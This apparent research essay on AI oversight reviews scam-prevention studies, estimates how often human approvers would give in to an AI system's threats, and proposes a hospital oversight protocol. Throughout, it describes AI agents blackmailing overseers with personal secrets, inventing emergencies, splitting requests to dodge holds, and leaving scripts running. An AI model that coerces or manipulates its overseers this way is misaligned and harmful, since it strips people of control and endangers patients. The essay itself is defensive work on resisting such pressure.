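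Employees' reports of phishing were correct 68 percent of the time, or 79 percent if reports of ordinary spam count as correct. Software sorted the reports first, so the IT department had to review only about one and a half a day. Employees did not tire of reporting over the 15 months, and those who got a message confirming that they had caught a malicious email went on to report more. In the last five months, the reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

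This worked because many people received the same message and only one had to report it. Individual employees were unreliable. Those who used computers most reported 22 percent of the fake emails they got, and those who used only specialised software reported under 8 percent. A blackmail message goes to a single person, who may be ashamed of its contents, so the group's speed is weak evidence of whether she would report it.

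People who have already fallen for a phishing email are even less likely to report it. Among employees who took a dangerous action and saw no training page, 6 percent reported the email straight afterwards, though some of the others had presumably not noticed anything wrong. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* notes that companies attach punishments to phishing exercises more often than rewards, which may further discourage reporting.

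### Warnings at the moment of decision

Warnings don't rely on people's memory because they appear when people are about to act. Lain and colleagues added warnings above the fake emails sent to some employees. Some warnings said only that the message looked suspicious, while others also listed the reasons. Employees who saw no warning took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for those who saw the short warning and 893 for those who saw the detailed one. Warnings prevented about two thirds of the dangerous actions, and the small difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

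This is the largest lasting effect in any of the trials, but the conditions were favorable. The company put the warnings only on its own fake emails, so every warning an employee saw was correct. Employees who had fallen for one fake could also have learned that the banner meant a test. A real filter flags many harmless messages, and people who have clicked past 50 false alarms will probably click past the next warning too.

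People in the middle of a scam also ignore warnings because they do not think they are being scammed, so a notice about scams seems meant for somebody else. *Mental States* asked 17 victims, most of them young women and many caught by fake job offers, about the alerts their payment app had shown. Nine had seen one. Six skipped it, taking it for a general notice or a fault in the app. Of those who did wonder about it, four explained it away themselves and two asked the scammer.

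To overcome this, the researchers then wrote two new warnings and tested them for two months on the Chinese payment service Alipay, whose parent company employed some of the researchers. Alipay's usual notice said to beware of fraud and listed some common types. The first warning said the current payment was very likely fraudulent, the other person might be using a fake identity, and the money would be hard to recover. The second told users that someone might be scamming them, named particular tricks, and advised them to check the order on the official platform before paying.

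| Warning | Users | Payments that proved fraudulent | Safe payments that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual notice | about 4 million | 0.24% | 94.6% |
| "Very likely fraudulent" | 43,015 | 0.13% | 90.4% |
| "You may be scammed" | 153,470 | 0.17% | 90.9% |

The paper gives no unit for its fraud figures, but recalculating its statistical tests gives roughly the reported results only if the figures are percentages. The figures imply 46 percent less fraud with the first new warning and 29 percent less with the second. The paper's stated improvements of 62 and 46 percent don't match these figures.

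Even the lower figures are impressive for a change of wording, and this trial, unlike Lain's, included false alarms. The first new warning prevented about one fraud for every 900 times it appeared, but the share of honest payers who gave up rose by about 4 percentage points. That is roughly 38 abandoned honest payments for each fraud prevented, although some of those payers presumably paid later.

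The new warnings changed the wording, length and icon together, so the trial can't show which change mattered. I would guess it was the direct statement about the payment being made, because the victims in the interviews had dismissed general notices. Two months may also be too short for regular users to get used to a new warning.

### Bank staff and customers who have been coached to lie

A bank teller, unlike a pop-up, can ask a customer a question and watch them answer it. AARP, an American organisation for older people, trains bank employees to do this in a programme called BankSafe. According to AARP, an evaluation by Virginia Tech found that trained staff saved customers 16 times as much money as untrained staff.

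If untrained staff saved almost nothing, trained staff could save 16 times as much and still prevent only a small part of what customers lose. The evaluation also relies on cases that staff noticed and reported. Training teaches them to report, so it would raise the count even if they stopped no more fraud than before. A better evaluation would compare scam losses among customers of trained and untrained branches, including losses from scams that staff missed.

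Scammers coach their victims on what to tell the teller, as the Social Security callers did, and a false but ordinary answer, such as money for home repairs, gives the teller no reason to suspect a scam. Asking whether someone has told the customer what to say may work better. That question worked with the supermarket customer buying gift cards, but this is a single case, and scammers could coach victims on that question too.

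Some victims cannot be persuaded that they are being scammed. Those interviewed for *Mental States* tended to look for information that supported the scammer's story, and stuck to their choice when others told them they were being cheated. One said she sometimes suspected the man but had to keep believing him because she had already lost so much. When persuasion fails, the bank can only refuse or delay the payment. Victims' resistance may partly explain why, in the Better Business Bureau survey, about half of the people whose bank or another organisation tried to step in still lost money.

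### Holds and imposed limits

Britain and Singapore have given banks and police more power to act whether or not the customer agrees. A British bank must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations have allowed it to wait until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs the time to investigate.

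Singapore's banks impose a 12-hour wait after a customer sets up a digital security token on a new phone. Since October 2025, its major banks have also held or rejected transfers that would, within a day, take out more than half the money in an account with at least S$50,000. Under the Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, police who reasonably believe that someone is about to pay a scammer can order banks to restrict that person's accounts for 30 days at a time, while still allowing money for living costs. Parliament passed the Act to protect people who refuse to believe that they are being scammed.

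These rules apply across a whole country, so there is no similar group without them to compare. Comparing national losses before and after a rule takes effect is a poor substitute, because scammers change their methods, governments bring in several measures at once, and officials sometimes change what they count, as the Indian figures on digital arrest showed. If losses fell by a tenth in the year after a new hold, the hold might have caused all of the fall or none of it.

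There are still good reasons to expect holds to work against a bluff. Four business days are enough for fear to subside and for somebody to check the story, and the customer can honestly tell the caller that the delay is out of her hands. It is also much harder for a scammer to keep a victim isolated for most of a week than to keep her on the phone for an afternoon. But a hold helps only if someone uses the time, because a customer who waits alone while the scammer rings every evening may be just as ready to pay at the end.

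Scammers can also get around a hold on bank transfers by having victims move money in amounts below the threshold, or by asking for gift cards, as the false Social Security officials did. The hold doesn't delay gift card purchases at a supermarket.

Holds also delay honest payments. In the Alipay trial, about 0.24 percent of the payments flagged as risky enough for a warning turned out to be fraudulent when customers saw the usual notice. Holding all of them would have delayed roughly 400 honest payments for each fraud. Some delays are only annoying, but others could make someone lose a flat or leave staff without their wages. Holds therefore have to be confined to strong suspicions or unusually large sums, which the British and Singaporean rules are meant to ensure.

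A restriction order has a greater downside, because an adult who may be competent loses control of their money on the judgement of the police. Thirty days of this is a small loss for someone about to send their savings to a man pretending to be a prosecutor, but a serious one for someone the police have misjudged.

### Call-backs and payee checks

A call-back defeats an impostor when the target does it properly, as the Social Security reports showed. Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of telling people to call back, so the evidence consists of reports like these and of the ways call-backs go wrong.

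Call-backs fail when the scammer supplies the contact, as when people in Yu and colleagues' mock scam rang the fictitious agency on its own number. The Social Security callers also defeated checks by faking the real agency's number on the target's phone and by having a second impostor ring as the local police. A call-back can only help if the target makes a new call, to a number found without the caller's help.

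Payee checks apply the same idea to bank accounts. The bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch. This can expose a supposed tax inspector who wants the money sent to a private individual. But the check confirms only who owns the account, not whether they are honest, so it fails if the scammer gives the account holder's real name and a story to explain it, such as that the account belongs to a court-appointed trustee.

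Another approach is to make senders prove who they are, so that the target has nothing to look up. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with very small businesses in Nigeria, which tested a tool for authenticating messages from a digital finance platform, along with short anti-fraud lessons. Well-timed lessons improved the owners' knowledge and their trust in digital finance. Authentication addresses a problem that lessons can't fully solve, which is that a good imitation may contain no clues. But it works only against impostors, and an AI system that threatens its own overseer would pass the test because it is the system it says it is.

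### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the measures by how good the evidence is, which is a different matter from how well they work.

| Measure | Kind of evidence | Result | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing training at work | Large randomised trials in two organisations | Ranged from 1.7 points fewer clicks to 27% more dangerous actions | 8 and 15 months |
| Warnings on emails | Randomised trial in one company, without false alarms | Two thirds fewer dangerous actions | 15 months |
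| Warnings on payments | Randomised trial on one platform | 29% to 46% less fraud | 2 months |
| Short fraud lessons | Randomised trial with imaginary investments | 40% less interest in frauds, gone within six months without a reminder | 6 months |
| Staff reporting | Records from one company, with no comparison group | First report probably within five minutes if 100 people are targeted | 15 months |
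| Trained bank staff | Trained and untrained staff compared on their own reports | 16 times as much money saved | Not comparable |
| Holds and restriction orders | National rules with no comparison group | Effect unknown | In force since 2024 and 2025 |
| Call-backs and payee checks | Victims' reports and known failures | Effect unknown | None |

Phishing training comes first because two careful trials both found that it achieves little. Holds come near the bottom because they are hard to test, but they may well be among the strongest measures. An experimenter can easily show different pop-ups to different customers, but releasing a suspicious payment at random is much harder to justify when a victim's savings may depend on it. Banks could still learn a good deal from borderline cases, for example by holding some payments for one day and others for three, and counting how many customers in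 each group cancelled.

### Do measures that need no cooperation last longer?

A hold seems likely to stay effective longer than a lesson, because it works even on a customer who has forgotten all her training. The evidence that lessons fade is good. Burke's lessons wore off within six months. Ho and colleagues cite several studies in which people's gains on security quizzes had vanished after four or five months, and one in which they lasted only a month.

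But alertness doesn't always fade. Reporting in Lain's experiment depended entirely on employees paying attention, and it held steady for 15 months. Employees could see a report button whenever they read their email, and hundreds of colleagues could make up for a day when one of them wasn't looking. The email warnings also relied on people reading them, and they still made a large difference over the same period. Knowledge fades when one person has to recall it unaided months after learning it.

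The claim that holds keep working is inferred from how they operate, because nobody has followed one for years against a comparison group. A hold doesn't depend on customers remembering anything, but attackers can adapt to it. Backups also protect an organisation without anyone being alert on the day of the attack, and ransomware gangs learned to delete them.

The organisation that runs a hold can also weaken it. *Mental States* describes the new Alipay warnings as commercially acceptable because more than 90 percent of safe payments still went through. Banks are also under pressure to let safe payments through, because they hear from honest customers they delay but seldom from those they save from a scam. Even a measure that needs no cooperation from the target depends on someone being willing to tolerate those complaints.

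## An estimate of how well human monitors would resist

This section estimates the chance that a professional approver will comply after reading one threat from an AI system. Nobody has measured how often trained overseers give in to such threats, so the estimate has to start from what other people did under other kinds of pressure.

### Where to start

The scam evidence offers several starting rates. They differ mostly because they count different groups of people and set different standards for giving in.

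| Rate | Share of whom | What counted as giving in |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | People who reported a fake tax demand | Losing money |
| 20% | Those of them who engaged with it | Losing money |
| 52% | Older adults reached by phone in the mock scam | Talking without scepticism, confirming details or giving digits |
| 15% | The same older adults | Giving four digits of a Social Security number |

In *Who Is Next?*, a survey of 11,218 people in Japan, 3.4 percent had fallen for fictitious billing fraud, in which a stranger demands payment of an invented bill. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 3 percent in the table, because it covers three years and includes people who never received such a demand.

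An approver has to read what the system sends her, so the 20 percent rate fits her better than the 3 percent rate. But she reads every message whether or not she believes it, and in this respect she is more like the older adults in the mock scam, most of whom had only picked up the phone. Of those adults, 15 percent gave the digits, which is reassuring because it is not far from 20 percent, although four digits are a small thing to give away.

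Twenty percent is a reasonable starting estimate, but a weak one, because it comes from about 6 people out of 30. With so few people, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 39 percent. DeLiema and colleagues also invited more than 90,000 people to take their survey and received only 1,408 usable responses.

### Adjusting for overseers

An overseer differs from a scam target in ways that could raise or lower this rate. The table gives a multiplier for each difference, where 1 leaves the rate unchanged.

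| Difference | Numbers behind it | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is real | 58% of ransomware victims whose backups failed paid | 1 to 3, by judgement |
| The system knows personal details | Callers who knew some got paid more often, by an unknown amount | Counted with real threats |
| The system can keep trying | None for threats | Treated separately below |
| Training | Anything from slight harm to 52% fewer failures | ½ to 1 |
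| A colleague within reach | 11% of nurses were ready to give an overdose, against 95% of nurses who were alone | ⅛ to 1 |
| The employer's support | None for individuals | 1, by judgement |
| She knows it is a machine | Studies conflict | 1, by judgement |

The multiplier for real threats is mostly a guess. Tripling 20 percent gives 60 percent, which is close to the share of organisations that paid a ransom when they couldn't restore their files. But a company that has lost its files is a poor model for how a person would respond when threatened with exposure of a secret.

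The most favourable result for training comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees through over 13,000 simulated phishing emails. Their susceptibility to phishing fell by 52 percent within six to eight months. Susceptibility can also fall because later emails are easier to spot, and the large randomised trials found much smaller benefits or none, so halving the rate is the optimistic end of the range.

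The colleague multiplier comes from the two nurse studies. It probably overstates how much colleagues help, because the nurses who could consult one another also knew the drug better. An employer's promise to stand by staff should also help, but no study has measured how much it helps individuals.

People in some experiments resisted improper instructions from an AI supervisor more than from a human one, which would justify a lower estimate of monitors' vulnerability. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) gives a reason for caution. In the study, 234 people played a repeated game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. When participants could chat with their partner, they cooperated with an AI chatbot at least as much as with a human. They also tended to cooperate with the AI unconditionally, while they matched a human partner's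 behaviour. These results show that people aren't automatically wary of a partner because it is software. They don't show how people respond to a hostile machine, since the AI rarely betrayed anyone first.

### The estimate

When an overseer can reach a colleague and the threat is only a bluff, both protections apply. At full strength, they would cut the rate of giving in from 20 percent to just over 1 percent (20% × ⅛ × ½). If neither works, the rate stays at 20 percent. So an estimated **1 to 20 percent** of such overseers would give in to a single threat, with about 70 percent confidence that the true average lies in this range.

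An overseer who is alone gets no help from colleagues in resisting a real threat, such as the release of letters the system actually has. If training still halves the 20 percent starting rate of giving in, the rate is 10 percent. If training does nothing and the real threat triples the starting rate, it is 60 percent. The estimate is therefore **10 to 60 percent**, with about 60 percent confidence. Both confidence levels are judgements, because the starting rate and most of the multipliers come from people in very different situations.

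On these figures, most supported overseers would resist a single bluff, and it is unclear whether most isolated ones would resist a real threat. Both ranges are for approvers. Overseers who can give in by doing nothing would probably give in more often.

Nuclear engineers have standard methods for a similar problem, estimating how often control room operators make mistakes, including under extreme stress. One method, SPAR-H, starts with a 1 percent chance of misdiagnosing a problem and multiplies it by five under extreme stress, which gives 5 percent. An older handbook, THERP, puts that chance at 25 percent. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, trace many of SPAR-H's numbers to the handbook and others to expert judgement. They add that data on extreme stress are scarce because such research is difficult and raises ethical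 problems.

The nuclear figures can't confirm the estimate, because they concern mistakes such as misreading a fault, and an overseer who gives in may understand exactly what she is doing. But if two established methods disagree by a factor of five about trained operators whom engineers have studied for decades, a narrow range for overseers would be hard to believe.

### What happens when the system keeps trying

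Even a low success rate becomes dangerous if the system can make many attempts. Suppose it makes fifty threats, each with a 3 percent chance of working, which is near the bottom of the range for supported overseers. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next, the chance that all fifty fail is 0.97 to the power of 50, or 22 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 percent. At 1 percent per attempt, that chance would be 39 percent, and at 20 percent, success would be practically certain.

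Requiring two people to approve the request greatly reduces the risk. If they decide independently, the chance that both give in to the same attempt is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09 percent. The chance of this happening at least once in fifty attempts is about 4 percent.

But two approvers may give in for the same reasons. They see the same message, may be equally tired, and have had the same year of good answers from the system. If *p* is each person's chance of giving in and *r* is the correlation between their responses (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match), the chance that both give in is

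*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.03 and *r* = 0.3, the probability that both approvers give in is 0.96 percent, about eleven times the figure for independent approvers. When one gives in, the other does so 32 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if they were independent.

| Who must give in | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 3% | 26% | 78% |
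| Two, independent | 0.09% | 0.9% | 4% |
| Two, correlation 0.1 | 0.4% | 4% | 17% |
| Two, correlation 0.3 | 1% | 9% | 38% |

Nobody has measured this correlation for people under threat, so 0.3 is only an illustration. Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a dose, but the second check may not be independent of the first. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90 percent of the required checks, though only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent. In most of the checks, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. An approver who sees that her colleague has already signed could be influenced in the same way, even if nobody has threatened her.

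The figures for two approvers also apply only if both must give in to the same attempt. If an approval stays valid once given, much of the protection from a second approver is lost, because the system can frighten one person in March and the other in June. Over fifty attempts, each has a 78 percent chance of giving in at least once, and the chance that both do is 61 percent, even if they are independent.

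But a system may not get fifty attempts. Suppose an overseer who refuses also reports the threat half the time, and a report ends the attempts. The system's chance of ever succeeding against single approvers is then 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.5), or about 6 percent, however many times it tries. If overseers report only one refused threat in ten, the chance rises to 24 percent. Overseers who refuse but don't report the threat, perhaps out of shame, therefore make the system much more likely to succeed.

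### If some people always give in

The estimate so far assumes that everyone has a 3 percent chance of giving in to each threat. The same rate would appear if 3 percent of people always gave in and the other 97 percent never did. Threatening one person fifty times would then have the same 3 percent chance of success as threatening her once. An employer could remove the danger by finding the 3 percent and giving them other work, so choosing staff would matter far more than limiting the number of attempts.

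This would not help an employer who couldn't identify them. A system that threatened fifty different people once each would still have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one who gives in.

Phishing tests can help to choose between these readings because employers send many emails to the same people. In the experiments by Lain and colleagues and Ho and colleagues, too many employees failed at least once for a small fixed group to be responsible. But in Lain's experiment, about 6 percent of employees took a dangerous action at least twice, compared with the 4 percent expected if everyone had been equally at risk, so some people were more vulnerable than others. Part of that difference arose because the experiment showed warnings to only some employees.

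*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing tests on 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for people who had not. If each person either always clicked or never did, those figures would have been 100 and 0 percent. The observed gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11 between a person's responses to consecutive emails. If responses to threats were equally correlated, and threats succeeded 3 percent of the time on average, the probability that at least one of fifty threats to the same person would succeed would be roughly 40 percent. This estimate uses the beta-binomial model, a standard way to account for differences in how likely people are to give in.

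Clicking may also make people somewhat more likely to click again. Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click, together with the training page it leads to, raises the chance of the next click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They attribute the rest of the gap to lasting differences between employees. They also found more repeat clicking when successive emails used similar cues, so an AI system that kept a record of what had worked on someone could succeed more often than these averages suggest.

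There is some evidence for fixed types among victims of mail fraud. *Who Experiences Mass Marketing Fraud in America?* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 934 people after postal inspectors intercepted their payments to fraudsters. These people had sent money between 1 and 168 times. In *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, another survey of known victims, 1.2 percent reported the highest frequency for all five kinds of fraud, which the researchers counted as 50 incidents in a year. A few people clearly pay again and again. But these surveys covered only people already known to have paid, so they can't show how many others would never pay, and fraudsters may write more often to people who have paid before.

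Phishing also mostly tests attention, and anyone can have a careless moment. A real threat exploits something lasting, such as a secret or a fear of losing a job. A reviewer who would do anything to keep her letters private today will probably feel the same next week. Sorting people into fixed types may therefore work better for real threats than for phishing, while the success of bluffs that work on tired or distracted people depends more on chance.

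Choosing staff may still be difficult, because no test identifies people who would give in to a threat. Experience is one possible guide. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* reports that during onboarding periods, new employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of successful phishing attempts, so they fell for phishing at least three times as often as everyone else. It would be prudent not to make a newcomer the only approver on a night shift.

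### Which factor matters most

Isolation affects the estimate more than the other three factors. Having a colleague within reach can divide the rate by eight, while training can only halve it. This difference partly reflects the choice of multipliers, but isolation would probably still have the largest effect with a smaller multiplier, because Milgram's experiments and the Social Security reports found that people gave in less when somebody else objected.

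There is a good argument that time pressure matters more. In the nuclear methods, the chance of misdiagnosing a fault is 10 percent when operators have 20 minutes, 1 percent when they have 30, and 0.1 percent when they have an hour. On that scale, 40 extra minutes matter far more than extreme stress does. But control room operators can use the time to read instruments and talk to one another. The hospital reviewer could calm down in an hour alone, but she still wouldn't know whether the system has her letters. More time probably helps most when a monitor has somebody to ask.

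The effect of shame is harder to estimate because shame works largely by isolating the reviewer. When a system threatens to expose a secret, colleagues might be able to help only if the reviewer feels less ashamed about telling them. The system's perceived expertise probably matters less when it makes an open threat than when it tells a plausible lie, because a reviewer can fear what the system might send to others without trusting its judgement.

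### Whether scam data overstate or understate the danger

The best reason to think scam data overstate the danger is that most scam victims don't know they are being scammed. Someone who pays a false tax inspector believes that the law requires it. The hospital reviewer, told to approve a request or see her letters published, knows she is being blackmailed. She also knows that approving would be wrong, has a duty to the patients, and works for an organisation that can investigate the system and shut it down. The survey's 20 percent describes people whom scammers had deceived, so it could be far too high for her.

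The best reason to think the data understate the danger is that scam targets can escape by realizing they are being deceived. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, by far the most common explanation among people who engaged but lost nothing was that something had felt wrong. A reviewer can't escape this way if the system really does have their letters.

Surveys may also miss people who gave in. In *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, 34.6 percent of the known victims reported no incidents in the past year. Some may have paid before then, but others had probably forgotten or did not want to say. If victims of tax scams also forgot or kept quiet, the true rates would be higher than the survey's.

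Which argument is stronger depends on whether the threat is real. If the threat is an open bluff and the overseer has colleagues nearby, the true rate is more likely in the lower half of the 1 to 20 percent range, because she knows the request is improper and somebody can help her check the threat. The upper half of the 10 to 60 percent range is plausible for a real threat against someone alone, because the scam data leave out the real threat that would make her give in. An AI system that can read its overseers' email is more likely to find something real to threaten them with, so for those overseers the higher range is safer to plan for.

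## Oversight protocols built on scam prevention

An employer can't rely on lone overseers' courage if as many as 60 percent might give in to a real threat, but it can arrange the work so that the AI system gains little when one gives in. The protocol proposed here is untested and borrows from scam prevention rather than from research on AI control (the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users). Its five measures counter time pressure, isolation, shame and perceived expertise, and its two rules give a system less reason to threaten anyone. The waiting times are starting points that a hospital can adjust.

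The protocol covers actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records, changing doses for many patients or giving an agent new permissions. It also covers changes to the protocol itself, because a frightened reviewer could otherwise switch off the approval requirement.

### Slow approvals and instant refusals

To counter time pressure, an approval takes effect only after a hold of perhaps four hours, and anyone involved can cancel it in the meantime. Refusing a request or pausing the system takes effect immediately and requires no reason, so a reviewer who is frightened or unsure always has a fast option that is usually safe. Only clinical staff can set deadlines, so any set by the system don't count.

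A wait gives fear time to fade and other people time to check, although nobody has measured how much bank holds reduce fraud. Singapore's 24-hour hold on large transfers is still a useful model. OCBC's *Safety and Security*, a bank help page, tells customers that the wait gives them time to cancel and that they cannot opt out. A hospital should forbid opting out too, or a blackmailer would demand that the reviewer waive the hold. The Singapore rule also adds up all transfers in a 24-hour period, so splitting a large payment doesn't avoid it. An agent could split an edit to 500 records into 50 smaller requests, so the hospital should count the records changed per day.

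Several of Singapore's banks also offer a "money lock". CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud* describes it as a way for customers to set aside savings that they cannot transfer digitally. A hospital could similarly lock its most dangerous actions, for example by letting staff delete backups only from inside the server room.

A hold also delays honest work. Fintech News Singapore reports that readers wrote to *The Straits Times* to complain about the delays. The hold applies even when customers move money to their own accounts at other banks, because the banks can't verify who owns those accounts. A hospital can't tell a coerced approval from a free one either, so it would have to delay every approval of a given kind. It could exempt routine work that staff have authorised in advance, as the banks exempt standing instructions and many bill payments.

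The hold fails if the reviewer is alone during it, because the system can demand that she neither cancel nor tell anyone. It also does nothing when the system is pressuring people to stay passive. Monitors therefore need the opposite default, where the system pauses if nobody deals with a serious alert within 15 minutes. Closing the alert should take two people. Some false alarms would then interrupt useful work.

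### A second decider and an outsider who can interrupt

To counter isolation, each request needs approval from both the first reviewer and a second decider. The second decider works elsewhere, has not seen the system's messages and doesn't know what the first reviewer decided. They get a short form stating which records would change, which doctor ordered the change and how to undo it. Separate software fills in the form from the hospital's records, so the system can't use the form to argue or threaten. Each approval expires with the request, so the system can't collect the two signatures months apart.

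The separation matters because nurses' double checks were seldom independent, and language models out-argued even elite debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people in those conversations whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A second decider who read the system's messages could be just as unsure who had written them. Even when separated, two people with similar training may make the same mistake.

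The hospital would need another qualified person at three in the morning, though several hospitals could share one. Someone who sees only a form also knows less about the case, and may refuse good requests or sign everything to clear the queue. The hospital could catch reviewers who sign everything by occasionally adding a request that plainly breaks the rules.

The other measure is a named duty officer from another department, whose phone number is on a printed card at every reviewer's desk. The officer can freeze any request and call any reviewer without giving a reason. The officer can never approve a request, so threatening the officer cannot get one through.

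People who tried to stop the Social Security scam often lacked such power or stepped in too late. DeLiema and Witt quote a customer who withdrew $1,500 and sent it to the scammer even though the bank teller sensed that something was wrong. By the time shop staff stepped in, most customers had already bought gift cards elsewhere. The officer should therefore get an automatic alert whenever a reviewer pauses a request, or when a message to the reviewer contains a deadline or a demand for secrecy.

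A carefully worded threat could get past that filter, and a reviewer who fears exposure may tell the officer that everything is fine. Asking her whether anyone has told her what to say may help the officer, as the supermarket manager asked the customer buying gift cards. The hospital would also have to pay for an officer around the clock, and reviewers would get unnecessary calls.

### Making it safe to report a threat

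Shame may keep a reviewer from reporting a threat, so she should be able to report it without revealing her secret. She tells the duty officer only that the system has threatened her. If investigators need the message read, one person outside her chain of command reads it, and her manager never sees it.

The hospital also promises in writing, before any threat is made, to support her. It will not punish her for receiving a threat, or for lawful private conduct that a blackmailer exposes. If she gives in but reports it within a day, it will not discipline her for the approval. It will pay for a lawyer and counselling, and help her get published material taken down.

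No trial has tested such a promise. In the compliance model, the promise reduces what she would lose by refusing. It might also encourage people who would otherwise blame themselves to come forward. In a 2015 study that DeLiema and colleagues cite, 47 percent of fraud victims blamed themselves.

The employer gives up little by making the promise until someone needs it, but the promise can't cover everything. If the letters show that the reviewer stole drugs from the ward, the hospital has to act, so the system keeps that leverage. Nor can an employer promise how the reviewer's husband will react. A careless reviewer could also invent a threat to excuse a bad approval, though the logs should reveal most false claims. Staff will stop believing the promise the first time a manager breaks it.

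### Checking a claimed emergency

To counter the system's perceived expertise, the reviewer calls an independent specialist whenever it claims there is an emergency. She calls from a telephone the system can't access, using a number from the printed card. She would call the duty pharmacist about a medication warning, or an engineer about a failing database.

Some scam targets protected themselves with a second telephone. One person in the survey by DeLiema and colleagues called their credit card company on another phone, and an employee told them to hang up on the scammer. In the Social Security reports, someone called the Phoenix police from a landline while the scammer was still on the other line. Both are single cases, not results from a trial.

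A call-back does not help if the specialist relies on a dashboard that the AI system controls. To check a dose, the pharmacist may need a nurse to read the pump at the bedside. An AI system that can imitate voices might also call the reviewer first and pose as the pharmacist. Singapore's banks planned to address a similar problem by having their apps confirm that a call from the bank is genuine, according to Fintech News Singapore. A hospital could send a confirmation to the reviewer's pager. Specialists would lose time to false alarms, and if none of them answered, the request would stay refused while staff used manual procedures.

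### Why a threatened overseer hands over the case

Once a reviewer reports a threat, she can no longer approve that request, and any approval she has already given becomes void. The hospital refuses the request and suspends the system from making others until investigators find out what happened. If someone submits the request again, the hospital picks two new deciders at random. The hospital has to tell the system about this rule in advance, or the rule can't deter threats.

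A system might try to exploit the handover by threatening strict reviewers until it gets a lenient one. American courts face the same problem when defendants threaten judges. Russell Holland, who had pleaded guilty to threatening the US president, obtained his sentencing judge's home telephone number and left threatening messages. The judge treated them as an attempt to manipulate the system and sentenced him anyway, and an appeals court upheld the decision. Bybee (2007) wrote in *United States v. Holland* that if every threat disqualified a judge, defendants could threaten one judge after another until they got the one they preferred. Judges who fear for their own or their family's safety may still step aside, and they should do so in close cases.

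Bybee also warns that a threatened judge may be lenient with the defendant to end the danger, or impose a harsher sentence for protection. The Seventh Circuit was concerned about harshness in *In Re Nettles* (2005), a case about a plot to destroy a Chicago courthouse. It reasoned that an outside observer would expect a judge who worked in the building to want the defendant convicted. A threatened reviewer might similarly refuse a correction that patients need.

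Courts leave most of these decisions to the judge. For overseers, the handover should be automatic, because frightened people may misjudge how fear affects them. An automatic handover would not reward threats as long as the request is refused by default. Suppose a fifth of reviewers are lenient and the hospital assigns them at random, so the system has a 20 percent chance of getting a lenient one. If each threat only brought in a new reviewer, one threat would raise that chance to 36 percent and two to 49 percent. If a threat ends the request, the chance stays at 20 percent.

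Threatened reviewers also have to return to work after the investigation. Otherwise, an AI could remove strict reviewers by threatening them. In a group of ten with two lenient members, removing four of the strict ones would raise the lenient share from a fifth to a third.

Shutdowns need a different rule, because the system gains from delay. If an overseer has ordered a shutdown and then receives a threat, the shutdown goes ahead, and other people decide whether to restart the system. If the threat arrives before she has decided, the system is paused automatically.

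Anyone who can fake a threat could use the handover to block a request or take a useful system offline for a while. The handover also doesn't help if the reviewer gives in and tells nobody. The patients' safety then depends on the second decider and the hold.

### Keeping overseers' private lives out of reach

The other rule is to give the system as little access as possible to personal data about its overseers. It can't open their email or personnel files, and it sees each of them only as "reviewer". Callers in the Social Security scam did better when they already knew personal details, and the models in Anthropic's tests found their leverage in company emails.

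The rule has almost no drawback if the system doesn't need staff data, but it would severely limit an email assistant. A hospital that wants such an assistant could choose overseers whose mailboxes it can't read. The rule can fail because much personal information is public. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer found its material through internet searches. A reviewer may also have told the system a lot about herself during a year of friendly conversation.

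### When patients cannot wait four hours

Holds could slow urgent safety work. Suppose a faulty update has multiplied some insulin doses by ten, and the agent asks to correct them. A patient could die during a four-hour hold. Staff should first look for a reversible step that needs no hold, such as suspending the affected orders and having doctors write new ones on paper. This protects patients during the hold, but it takes staff away from other work.

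If there is no such step, the hospital needs an emergency procedure. The specialist and the second decider both use sources the system doesn't control to confirm the danger. The correction then takes effect immediately, but only for the patients they name, and the hospital keeps a copy of the old records.

A system could invent emergencies to avoid the hold, so someone should review every use of the emergency exception the next day. If a tenth of all requests go through as emergencies, the hold is probably not protecting much. Some delays will still do harm, and nobody yet knows how that harm compares with the harm from coerced approvals.

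### The ten-minute threat, minute by minute

Suppose the hospital reviewer is alone on a night shift when she receives the ten-minute threat from the opening case. The full protocol is in place, and the duty officer answers promptly.

At minute 0, she presses "pause", which freezes the request and blocks the agent's outgoing messages, including any waiting on the hospital's servers. She doesn't have to reply or decide whether the threat is a bluff.

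*Minute 1.* The pause automatically alerts the duty officer, so she doesn't have to find the courage to make a call.

In minute 2, the officer calls her and asks whether anyone has told her to keep quiet. She says the agent has threatened her, without saying what it threatened to reveal. From then on, she can't approve the request.

In minutes 3 to 5, security staff cut the agent's access to email and the internet and look for scripts it may have left running elsewhere. The hospital waits until they have finished before telling the agent that its request has been refused and that the reviewer cannot reverse the decision. If the agent learned this sooner, it might send the letters while it still could.

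Suppose that at minute 6 the agent claims on the approval screen that patients will get the wrong drugs unless the edit goes through. The officer calls the duty pharmacist, who has nurses check the next doses against the doctors' original orders.

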